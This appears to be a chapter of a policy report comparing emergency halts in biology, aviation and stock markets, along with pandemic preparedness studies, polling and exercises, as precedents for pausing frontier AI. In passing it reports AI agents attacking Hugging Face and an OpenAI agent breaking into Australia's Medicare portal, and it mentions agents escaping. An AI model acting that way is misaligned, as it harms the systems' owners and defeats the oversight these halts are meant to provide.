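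The second pause began with a presidential order on May 5, 2025, one day before a stricter policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On June 18, NIH gave research institutions until June 30 to review their projects and report any that qualified as dangerous (Elliott, 2025), so it depended on institutions to identify their own risky work.

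The government missed its own deadline for a new policy by almost eleven months. In September 2025, Reason (2025) found no new policy and some indications that NIH was still funding risky virology. The policy appeared on July 28, 2026, and turned the temporary pause into an explicit prohibition on the most dangerous research (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). The 2025 suspension would still end only after agencies published guidance and set up a way to review doubtful projects.

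Under the new policy, officials also now identify dangerous research by its likely consequences instead of relying on a limited list of pathogens, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. This test can cover dangers that nobody has listed yet, but it is harder to apply than a list, which anyone can check, because someone has to judge each project. AI regulators face the same choice between a computing threshold and an assessment of what a model can do.

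Frontier AI shares one advantage with these fields in that only a few organisations can do the most dangerous work. But the biologists who agreed to stop ran the experiments themselves, whereas the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* cannot stop their companies. The cryptography research that three AI companies reportedly paused in 2026 is a closer match because that field is similarly narrow.

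Governments have much less control over AI through funding. All the American policies that Epstein reviews, up to the one from 2024, apply only to government-funded research, and frontier developers get most of their money from investment and sales. Fouchier's case shows how easily a laboratory with other funding can resume work. The suppliers of chips and computing power could play a role like NIH's, because a large training run needs them as much as a virology laboratory needs its grant. But they would have little reason to refuse a paying customer unless a law or contract required it, and some developers own their data centres.

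### Clearing the sky on September 11

On September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) carried out the first unplanned shutdown of American airspace. New York controllers stopped all take-offs in their region at 9:06 a.m. After a third hijacked plane hit the Pentagon at 9:37, the FAA ordered the more than 4,500 aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport as soon as practical. The sky was clear of civilian flights by 12:16 p.m., according to the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021).

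Nobody had planned for this situation. Officials had a Cold War procedure for clearing the sky before a Soviet attack, but they invoked a modified version only later that morning. AIN (2007), an aviation news service, reported that the command centre's actions were "cobbled from common sense and best available information". The formal notice suspending operations came at 11:06, two hours after New York had started suspending them.

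Improvisation worked because controllers were scaling up a familiar procedure. They often hold planes on the ground for bad weather. They could speak to most pilots by radio, watch them on radar, and count on them wanting to land. An AI developer can practise switching off its own systems, but a government trying to stop every developer would have no comparable way to track them, and some might not want to stop. In July 2026, it took several days to find out whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

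The FAA also needed help from abroad. Canada closed its airspace within an hour and accepted more than 100 diverted flights from overseas, according to AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001). A sudden halt to a popular AI model would also leave its users without service, and some would need to switch to another model or an older version.

Reopening took much longer than closing. Most airports reopened within days under new security rules, but Reagan National, close to the Pentagon, stayed shut for almost a month. Many FAA employees worked 14 to 16 hours a day for the next 45 days on security directives, reopening plans and congressional hearings. An AI security institute that expected to help with a restart would need enough staff to handle a similar workload for several weeks after the emergency ended.

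### The 737 MAX and the country that waited

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day, and other countries followed. American officials at first saw "no basis" for a grounding, according to The Jakarta Post's *Cleared for takeoff* (2020). President Trump announced a grounding on March 13, and the FAA issued the order shortly afterwards.

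After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, a congressional committee later disclosed. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It may have expected the fix to arrive in time, but the second crash came about three months after the estimate. An automatic rule tied to such estimates might have grounded the planes before then.

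Countries could ground the 737 MAX separately because each controls its own airspace. China did not need permission from Boeing or the US government, and anyone could see whether the planes were flying. A government can similarly block a foreign AI model from its own market, but it cannot stop the developer from training the next one. Boeing likewise kept building the 737 MAX until January 2020. In the June 2026 recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, one government's order made the models unavailable in every country.

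Aviation law also settles which aircraft count as "similar", a question that Alaga and Schuett left open for AI models. Every 737 MAX belonged to a certified type and had the same flight-control software, so evidence from one crash applied to the whole fleet. AI models have no certified types, and two models from different companies may share a dangerous ability for different reasons.

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service on November 18, 2020, after a 20-month grounding. That day, the agency required airlines to correct the unsafe condition, set minimum pilot training and withdrew the grounding order, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Validation* says the FAA carried out its evaluation jointly with regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union. Other countries still decided for themselves when to follow. PlaneFYI's *Boeing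 737 MAX* reports that European regulators added requirements in January 2021 and that China did not approve the plane until December 2021.

The Boeing 737 MAX's return to service is the most complete restart among these precedents, because the requirements were public and several regulators examined the same evidence. But the investigators knew which software had pushed the planes' noses down, and engineers could change it without altering the rest of the aircraft. Researchers often cannot identify which part of an AI model causes a dangerous behaviour, and retraining the model may change other behaviour as well.

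### Market halts that start by themselves

American stock exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. These halt trading automatically, so no official has to decide whether there is a crisis. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

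Before 2020, the US stock market's market-wide circuit breakers had halted trading only once, on October 27, 1997. The exchanges had set the limits in points rather than percentages, and the Dow had risen so much that a fall of about 7% was enough to close the market for the day. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year. A limit on AI training set as a fixed number of operations could become outdated in the same way, as cheaper chips make large training runs common.

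In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the 7% limit halted American trading four times. The World Federation of Exchanges found that selling pressure eased after these halts and that traders tended to hold back just before them. The federation has an interest in this finding because it represents the exchanges that run the breakers. However, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market, although volatility was greater immediately after trading resumed. Both studies cover the same four halts in a single crisis, when the Federal Reserve was also intervening heavily.

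China's stock market circuit breaker, introduced at the start of 2016, lasted four trading days. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. On January 4, the index fell 5%, and once trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in seven minutes. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) quotes a trader saying investors "rushed to the door". On January 7, the index hit both limits within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the mechanism that evening (BOFIT, 2016).

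Economists call this rush the magnet effect. Someone who wants to sell today and expects the market to close after a 7% fall has a reason to sell at 6%, which pushes the price closer to the limit. In a theoretical model by Hui Chen and colleagues, described by MIT Sloan, a circuit breaker can change prices and trading before prices reach the limit. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that analysts blamed China's limits, which they considered too low and too close together. The Chinese regulator denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but conceded that it had done more harm than good.

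The American design gives traders less reason to rush. The first halt lasts only 15 minutes, and the market then has to fall another six percentage points to trigger the next one, compared with two in China.

### Whether an AI trigger would speed up work just below it

Nobody has tested whether a published AI trigger would have a magnet effect, but it would probably depend on whether the trigger stopped every company or only the one that crossed the limit.

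If one failed test would stop every company, each would want to finish as much as possible beforehand. Suppose a company can finish a model in ten weeks with full safety checks or in seven weeks with fewer, so cutting the checks normally saves three weeks. Suppose also that a 26-week joint pause is equally likely to begin at any time in the next 26 weeks, and that companies may keep using models they have already finished. There is a 3 in 26 chance that the pause begins between the two finishing dates, in which case cutting the checks saves another 26 weeks. This adds three weeks on average, doubling the expected saving to six weeks. If everyone expects the pause to begin within 13 weeks, the expected saving is nine weeks, three times the normal amount.

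A pause that also covered similar models finished recently would remove the extra reward for hurrying, because finishing before the deadline would no longer exempt a model. Alaga and Schuett's scheme does something like this, since developers would have to restrict similar models already in use. A shorter first halt would also reduce the reward. If the pause in the example lasted two weeks instead of 26, hurrying would gain only about a day and a half more than it would without a trigger.

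A trigger that stops only the company that crosses it gives companies a reason to stay just below the limit. If the limit were 10²⁶ training operations, a company could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and improve the model in ways that the limit does not count. If the limit were a test score, the company could train the model to score just below it. Very few companies would then cross the limit, however dangerous their models were.

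Keeping the trigger secret might prevent some of this behaviour, but it would also stop companies from preparing and make the scheme difficult for a rival government to trust. A better design would publish the trigger, make the first step mild and short, and leave a wide gap before the severe one. Unannounced tests by outside evaluators would make it harder to stay just below the limit.

### Automatic stops and human judgement

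| Stop | Trigger | Authority | Length | How others saw compliance | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974 | A forecast of hazards | Scientists' voluntary agreement | 7 months | Publications, conferences | A vote, then NIH rules |
| H5N1, 2012 | Outcry over two papers | 39 researchers | A year, instead of 60 days | Publications | The researchers' own declaration |
| US virus research, 2014 | Laboratory accidents | White House, through funding | 38 months | Grant decisions | A new review process |
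| US virus research, 2025 | A change of policy | The president, through funding | More than 14 months | Institutions' reports | Prohibition, with a review process to follow |
| US airspace, 2001 | Hijackings | FAA | A few days for most airports | Radar | Reopening in stages |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Two crashes | Each country's regulator | 20 months in the US | Planes visibly on the ground | Required repairs and training |
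| US markets, 2020 | A 7% fall | Exchange rules | 15 minutes each time | Trading records | Automatically |
| Chinese markets, 2016 | Moves of 5% and 7% | Exchange rules | 15 minutes, then the rest of the day | Trading records | Automatically, but the regulator withdrew the rule |

Automatic stops begin sooner, and nobody can delay them by lobbying an official. But they need a measurement that everyone accepts. A stock index is unusually suitable because it is public and updates all day, and AI has no equivalent. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace would have been too uncertain to show whether the company had broken a treaty limit of twice the earlier rate. Some narrower events, such as an agent connecting to a server outside its permitted network, are easier to measure and would make better automatic triggers.

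People can also adapt a stop to circumstances that no rule covered, as the controllers did in 2001. But they can wait too long, as the FAA did in 2019. Officials who ground a plane unnecessarily face immediate complaints from airlines and manufacturers, whereas the harm from waiting may never happen. An official deciding whether to halt a popular AI model would feel similar pressure. Once a warning reached a certain level, a rule could require the official to either act or publish a reason for not acting. This would make delay harder without forcing a halt.

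The stops differ most consistently in how they end. Market halts ended on time, while the H5N1 pause lasted about six times as long as its organisers had announced, and the policy due 120 days after the 2025 order took 449 days. Both delayed cases had to wait for governments to write rules. The 1974 pause ended roughly on schedule, probably because the scientists had asked for a meeting at a set time and invited people who could agree on a result. A company deciding whether to join an AI pause would want to know whether it was likely to end on schedule. If the company expected a 60-day pause to last a year, it might refuse to join or prepare to break the agreement.

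After an ambiguous test result, a pause that ends automatically unless a named judge extends it would reduce this worry. After an escape or an unexplained attack, it would be safer to follow the example of the 737 MAX grounding and keep the system off until its developer has found the cause and shown independent experts that the repair works.

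## Preparedness scores, public trust and results in real disasters

COVID-19 can help show whether countries that prepare usually do better in a crisis, which a single case such as the 737 MAX grounding cannot. Almost every country faced the same virus within a few months, and experts had scored most countries' preparedness just before it arrived. There has been no comparable test for AI, so the pandemic studies are among the best evidence on whether plans and capacities save lives.

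### How the scores work

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative helps produce, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100. Its 37 indicators fall into six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment". The last covers conditions outside medicine, such as government effectiveness, inequality and public confidence in the authorities. The scorers use only public information, so a country may get no credit for a capacity that isn't publicly documented.

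The WHO started the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) after the 2013–16 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. A government volunteers and first assesses itself. Outside experts then visit and agree on scores from one to five with local officials. The evaluation covers 19 core capacities, such as laboratories and disease surveillance, and more than 100 countries have taken part. The WHO designed the JEE to help countries find gaps and write national action plans, not to rank them.

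The Joint External Evaluation (JEE) and the Global Health Security (GHS) Index mostly agree. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider and colleagues, 2020) found a correlation of 0.82 between them, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Both also show large gaps in preparedness. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* (Maruta and Moyo, 2022) reports that 42 African countries scored 40% overall on the JEE's capacities and 32% on the GHS Index.

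### First and second place

The first GHS Index, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Reported COVID-19 deaths later passed one million in the United States and 200,000 in the United Kingdom. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, puts the American death rate at more than twice the global average. Vietnam, Uruguay and Norway had lower preparedness rankings but did better.

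Reported deaths somewhat exaggerate how badly the United States did, because countries that test more people also find more COVID-19 deaths. Excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, are a fairer measure. The United States did badly by that measure but was far from the worst, according to *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*. Russia, Mexico and many countries in Eastern Europe and Latin America had higher rates. Still, people would expect a better result from the country with the top preparedness score.

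Early statistical studies across many countries found that better-prepared countries tended to have slightly more deaths. Haider and colleagues found weak correlations of 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE with deaths per million in the first half of 2020. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom over a longer period. The correlation between score and death rate was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, when better-prepared countries had fewer deaths. The scores had not changed, so the result depended heavily on when the data ended. An early assessment of how countries handled an AI emergency could be just as misleading, particularly if the countries that looked hardest for incidents reported the most.

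### Two large studies with different answers

The best-known study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022, in *The Lancet*), covers 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It looks separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of infected people died. It adjusts infections for things governments cannot easily change, such as season, altitude and national income, and adjusts the fatality rate for age, income and several health risks. It then tests whether the remaining differences correlate with any of 28 factors that policy can influence.

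Neither the JEE nor the GHS Index, nor any of their components, had a meaningful link with infection or fatality rates. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but kept both rates low. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially one another, had fewer infections. The researchers estimated that if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, and if trust caused the difference, infections worldwide would have been 12.9% lower for trust in government and 40.3% lower for trust between people. Both estimates have wide ranges, 5.7% to 17.8% and 24.3% to 51.4% respectively.

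A year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the scores. They divided each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the deaths it would have had at American death rates for each age group, and did this for 183 countries. If two countries each lost 2,000 people per million, but the older one would have lost 3,000 at American rates and the younger one 1,000, their ratios would be 0.67 and 2. By this measure the younger country did three times worse, although both had the same death rate.

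This correction moved the correlation between the GHS Index and excess deaths from near zero (0.11) to −0.39. After the researchers also adjusted for national income, each extra five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. For a country that would have lost 1,000 people per million at American rates, that is about 210 fewer deaths per million. The United States remained an exception, with a higher ratio than 40 of 57 high-income countries.

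Ledesma and colleagues corrected for age and under-reporting, which explains why their result differs from those of 2020. These corrections don't explain the disagreement with Bollyky and colleagues, who also adjusted fatality for age and used estimates that included unreported deaths. Both teams took those estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME).

The choice of outcome is a more likely reason. Deaths depend on both infections and the fatality rate, so small reductions in both can combine into a larger one. If preparation reduced infections by 10% and the fatality rate by 10%, deaths would fall by 19%. A study of total deaths might detect that drop even if separate tests of infections and the fatality rate missed the smaller ones.

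The two teams also treated income differently. Rich countries score higher and can pay for vaccines and hospitals, so a study that corrects too little for income counts some benefits of wealth as benefits of preparedness. A study that corrects too much removes the benefits of preparedness that wealth paid for. Ledesma and colleagues assumed that each extra dollar of income per person mattered equally, although an extra $2,000 probably changes more in a poor country than in a rich one. Several of the *Lancet* researchers replied in 2024, arguing in their article's title that such assessments "must properly account for national income".

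The favourable result also depends on which death estimates are used. Ledesma and colleagues themselves report that the link disappeared when they replaced IHME's estimates with those of the WHO or *The Economist*. For countries that score below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Many of these countries have few reliable death records, so researchers use statistical models to estimate deaths. If a model predicts more deaths where the health system is weak, it may partly create the link that researchers find. IHME's figures could still be closer to the truth, since one study of bodies in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as officials had reported. Three of the paper's eight authors also worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to make the index, so it matters that other teams have tested the result.

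### Later studies

Countries with better surveillance count deaths more completely, as Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. This helps explain why well-prepared countries appeared to do so badly in 2020.

In *The Global Health Security Index*, published in December 2025, Boyd, Baker and Wilson separated islands from other places, because an island can close its borders more easily. On 47 islands, the scores had no meaningful relationship with excess deaths. Elsewhere, a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were ten points higher. The researchers adjusted for corruption and for income, using a scale on which a doubling of income counts the same in a poor country as in a rich one, which answers part of the objection about wealth.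 Islands had far fewer excess deaths on average, whatever their scores, with 59 per 100,000 against 193 elsewhere. The favourable result for non-islands excludes the United Kingdom, which ranked second, because the researchers counted it as an island.

In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang and colleagues (2026) used only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records, which avoids most of the modelling. They found a link between preparedness and fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link faded later, and weakened when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately.

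| Study | Places compared | Outcome | Result for higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Countries worldwide | Reported deaths to July 2020 | Slightly more deaths |
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 | Infections and fatality to September 2021 | No meaningful link |
| Ledesma and colleagues, 2023 | 183 | Excess deaths, 2020–21, adjusted for age | Fewer deaths with IHME's estimates, no link with two others |
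| Boyd and colleagues | 142 non-islands and 47 islands | Excess deaths, 2020–21, adjusted for age | Fewer deaths, except on islands |
| Jang and colleagues | 59 | Excess deaths, 2020–24 | Fewer deaths at first, then a fading link |

These studies suggest that the capacities measured by the indices probably helped somewhat in the first two years. They give little support to the belief, made popular by the American and British results, that preparedness was useless. But the benefit is too uncertain to express as a single figure.

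### What a comparison of countries cannot show

Preparedness was not randomly assigned to countries. A competent government may write good plans and also run good hospitals, persuade people to take vaccines and keep corruption low. In both Ledesma's and Boyd's results, the risk environment category, which mostly measures this general competence, had the strongest link with fewer deaths. It was also the only category still linked with fewer deaths when Ledesma and colleagues used the other death estimates. A weak government that copied a strong government's plans might gain much less than the correlation implies.

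The trust results have a similar problem, and the direction of influence is also unclear. Bollyky and colleagues used trust surveys from 2017 to 2021, so some respondents may have answered after the pandemic began and trusted their government because it had kept infections low. Trust between people also tends to be low where inequality and corruption are high, and either could have made the pandemic worse. The researchers say their study was not designed to identify causes. Ledesma and colleagues linked fewer deaths to public confidence in government, but not to trust in the government's medical advice once they had allowed for income.

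A total score also cannot distinguish a plan that failed from one that officials never used. Ledesma and colleagues attribute the poor American response partly to differences between states' measures, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public. These problems do not show that the United States lacked the laboratories and experts for which it earned points.

The same could happen with AI. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, Australia had an AI Safety Institute, national cyber officials and an address for security tips, and it would probably have scored points for all three on a preparedness index. But the institute didn't learn of the breach until 92 days later. An index of AI preparedness would be more useful if it measured how long a test message took to reach someone with the power to act.

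The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, thought the scores' failure to predict results called for a "fundamental reassessment". It wanted measures of how decision-making holds up under stress. In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto and colleagues (2023) question whether prediction is the right test. Their doubt seems reasonable for the JEE, which is like a fire inspector's list of broken alarms: the list is useful even if the number of faults doesn't predict which building will burn down. The argument is weaker for the GHS Index, because it publishes a ranking that encourages people to compare countries.

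The findings on trust carry over to AI only in part. Pandemic measures depended on millions of people staying at home, wearing masks and accepting vaccines, and any of them could refuse. An AI halt needs a few developers and cloud companies to comply, and their trust in one another is a separate problem. Public trust matters more for how long the halt lasts. People who don't believe the official explanation can switch to a foreign service, run a downloaded model or press politicians to end the halt. This pressure would be much stronger after a popular model is recalled than during a pause on training, which would take nothing from users at first.

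### Why governments under-prepare

Even if preparedness saves lives, politicians may gain little from paying for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American data on natural disasters, government spending and election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness reduced future damage by about $15.

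Short terms of office are part of the reason, but probably not all of it. If the $15 of benefit arrived evenly over 15 years, a president who spent the dollar at the start of a four-year term would still prevent $4 of damage before the next election. The larger difficulty is that nobody can see damage that did not happen. A family that would know who sent a relief cheque after a flood may not know that a new drain kept its house dry.

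The incentive stays the same from one election to the next, so under-preparation is chronic. After a disaster, attention and money go first to the victims. By the time officials could prepare for the next one, voters have lost interest, and the budget for an empty emergency centre is easy to cut. The official who cuts it will probably have left the job before anyone needs the centre.

The $15 figure should not be applied to AI, because it comes from hazards such as floods and storms, which recur often enough for researchers to compare damage with and without protection. No such record exists for AI emergencies, and a plan for a type of emergency that never occurs would save nothing. But the political incentive is likely to be similar. Shutting down a dangerous model would make the news, while an official who spent a year agreeing contacts and restart conditions with developers would have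 nothing to show voters if all went well.

Many AI preparedness measures cost little, so they need less voter support than a flood barrier does. But they still take officials' time, and developers may lobby against a draft shutdown order long before anyone uses it.

### Worry about AI

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under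 human control.

This worry began before the summer's disclosures. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans already held that view in February. The two surveys worded their questions and answers differently, so the extra percentage point doesn't indicate a change. The July breach may have made people more worried, but these figures don't show that it made many more people want a slower pace.

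Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked what US companies should do, 47% said they should slow down and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

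Support for stopping depends a good deal on the wording of the question and the choices offered. In an October 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. About half that share chose stopping in the Quinnipiac poll, which also offered a slowdown. The institute's result also needs caution because it has campaigned for a pause since 2023. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* needs similar caution, as it is also a survey by an advocacy group. It found that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but it asked them only to agree or disagree with that statement, a format that tends to produce agreement.

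### Trust in the people who would order a halt

People who worry about AI can still reject a halt because they distrust whoever orders it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% must be in both groups. If those leaders announced a joint pause for safety reasons, many of these people might suspect a commercial motive. Gallup (2026) found similarly low trust in business generally. Only 27% of Americans trusted companies "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

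Politicians would not necessarily do better. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of how President Trump was handling AI and 67% disapproved. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

However, low approval does not mean that people would oppose a halt. Ortutay and Sanders quote a teacher in Utah who was frustrated with Trump for refusing to regulate AI companies. Someone like this might welcome an order to stop a dangerous model, even from a president they otherwise disliked, while someone who approved of the president for leaving companies alone might be angry about it. To measure support for a halt, pollsters would have to ask about it directly.

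Americans also disagree about who should oversee AI. A Fox News poll from December 2025 found that eight in ten voters wanted careful development. Asked who should oversee it, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first even though few people trust its leaders, but 28% is still a low figure, and some voters may have chosen the industry for its expertise. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, another Fox News poll found that most voters thought AI was moving too fast for the government to regulate properly.

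Scientists seem to have more support. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Americans' top three choices to make decisions about advanced AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth. This suggests that officials should let independent experts, rather than a politician or a chief executive, explain the evidence for a halt, as the cryptographers did in November.

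Most of these figures are American, but an international pause would also depend on opinion in other countries. A 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own government, 37% the United States and 27% China. A joint American and Chinese announcement might therefore persuade fewer people in other countries than the same announcement from their own governments.

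### How much trust a pause would need

No study has found how much public trust is enough for an AI pause, and there may be no single level. People would find a weekend without one chatbot much easier to accept than six months without any new models. The reason for the pause, who announces it and which services people lose would all affect how long the public put up with it.

The existing polls mostly ask about a slowdown that requires no sacrifice from respondents. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. But people may answer differently if they would be personally affected. In a Politico poll that RealClearPolling describes, 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12% if it added $50. Support for a halt could fall just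 as sharply if people had to give up a tool they used at work.

A survey experiment could measure this. Researchers would describe the same dangerous test result to everyone, but randomly vary who orders the halt, how long it lasts and which services stop. They would then ask respondents whether they would accept the halt, look for another model or want their representative to oppose it. Reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two groups requires about 390 people in each. Comparing six possible authorities, including the president, an AI security institute and a panel of scientists, would therefore require about 2,350 people, slightly more than AP-NORC interviewed.

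People's behaviour during a withdrawal is better evidence than their predictions of it. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days in June, it and its competitors could have counted how many users waited, how many moved to another model and how quickly they returned. If they kept those records, researchers could still compare countries where governments explained the order with countries where governments said little. A polling organisation could also have a panel ready and interview the same people before, during and after the next withdrawal. Those interviews would also show whether trust helped people accept the halt or a well-run halt created the trust.

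## What exercises and simulations show

Governments can learn how their staff would handle the next recall by rehearsing it. Health officials have held such exercises for decades, and a few organisations have begun to hold them for AI. Exercises are good for finding gaps in a plan, but those held before COVID-19 achieved little where nobody closed the gaps afterwards.

### Discussing a response and carrying it out

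*The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes exercises where people discuss what they would do from those where they carry it out.

| Kind | What happens | What it can test | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | People talk through a scenario with a facilitator, often covering several days in a few hours | Whether agencies understand the plan and one another's roles | Whether anyone answers the phone |
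| Command-post exercise | Leaders run the response from their control rooms in real time | Coordination and the flow of information | Whether front-line staff can carry out the orders |
| Full-scale exercise | Staff at every level carry out the plan with the proper equipment | Timing, equipment and work under pressure | Steps too costly or dangerous to take for practice |

If OpenAI and the Australian government had held a tabletop exercise on a Medicare breach, someone would probably have said that the company would notify Services Australia, and the participants would have moved on. A live test could have shown that an email to the agency might go unread for almost 36 hours.

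Tabletop exercises are popular because they are cheap. English hospitals must hold one every year, but a major live exercise only every three years. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler simulations, which fall between the two, can teach hospital staff many of the same things as full-scale exercises.

### Exercise Cygnus and its 22 lessons

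In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a flu pandemic in the UK. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, with up to half the population affected and 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) lists 22 detailed lessons from the exercise and quotes the organisers' conclusion that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

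Four months later, a ministerial subcommittee discussed pandemic flu without mentioning that conclusion. It set up a board to improve preparedness and then never met again. The board stopped meeting for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for the UK to leave the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, the government had still not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons, and it had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care.

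The board did produce a draft law for a flu pandemic. Officials adapted it into the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. Unlike building up social care, drafting it was a task a small team could finish without a large budget.

Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the inquiry that planning for a no-deal Brexit had made the government "match fit" for COVID-19, because it had recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could move to the pandemic response. The inquiry heard that the planning had also improved officials' knowledge of supply chains. But the inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway. An AI preparedness office would face the same pressure, since people who plan for a future emergency are easy to reassign to a current one.

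Cygnus was also flawed because it started in the seventh week of its imaginary pandemic, too late to practise stopping the virus early. A smaller exercise in February 2016, Exercise Alice, did consider early containment. Its participants dealt with 50 imaginary cases of MERS, a deadly coronavirus, and discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people. They asked for a plan comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation, but the health department assigned none of the exercise's 12 actions to anyone, and the comparison remained unfinished. The Local Government Association, whose members would have had to plan for quarantine locally, first heard of Exercise Alice in 2022.

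### Crimson Contagion and Exercise Pegasus

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a similar series, Crimson Contagion, in 2019. It began with a tabletop exercise in January and ended with a four-day functional exercise in August, according to a City of Chicago (2019) presentation. In the scenario, tourists spread a new flu from China, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. HuffPost summarises a critical draft assessment, along with a *New York Times* report that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons.

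HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) begins its findings with legal authorities, funding and planning. The exercise also exposed confusion about which agency did what. HHS dated the report January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case. In March, the White House transferred leadership of the response from HHS to the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

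Crimson Contagion is weaker evidence of neglect than Cygnus. British officials had more than three years to act, while American officials had about five months, too little time to change a law or build a factory. But the Americans had received many earlier warnings. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), a report by the US government's audit office, counted 74 interagency biological exercises from 2009 to 2019. The auditors found long-standing problems and found that the agencies did not routinely examine the results together for patterns and causes.

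The UK held its next big exercise, Pegasus, on three days in autumn 2025. Thousands of people responded to a new virus from a fictional island as it emerged, spread and became a pandemic, according to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). Pegasus therefore included the stage when containment might still work, which Cygnus did not.

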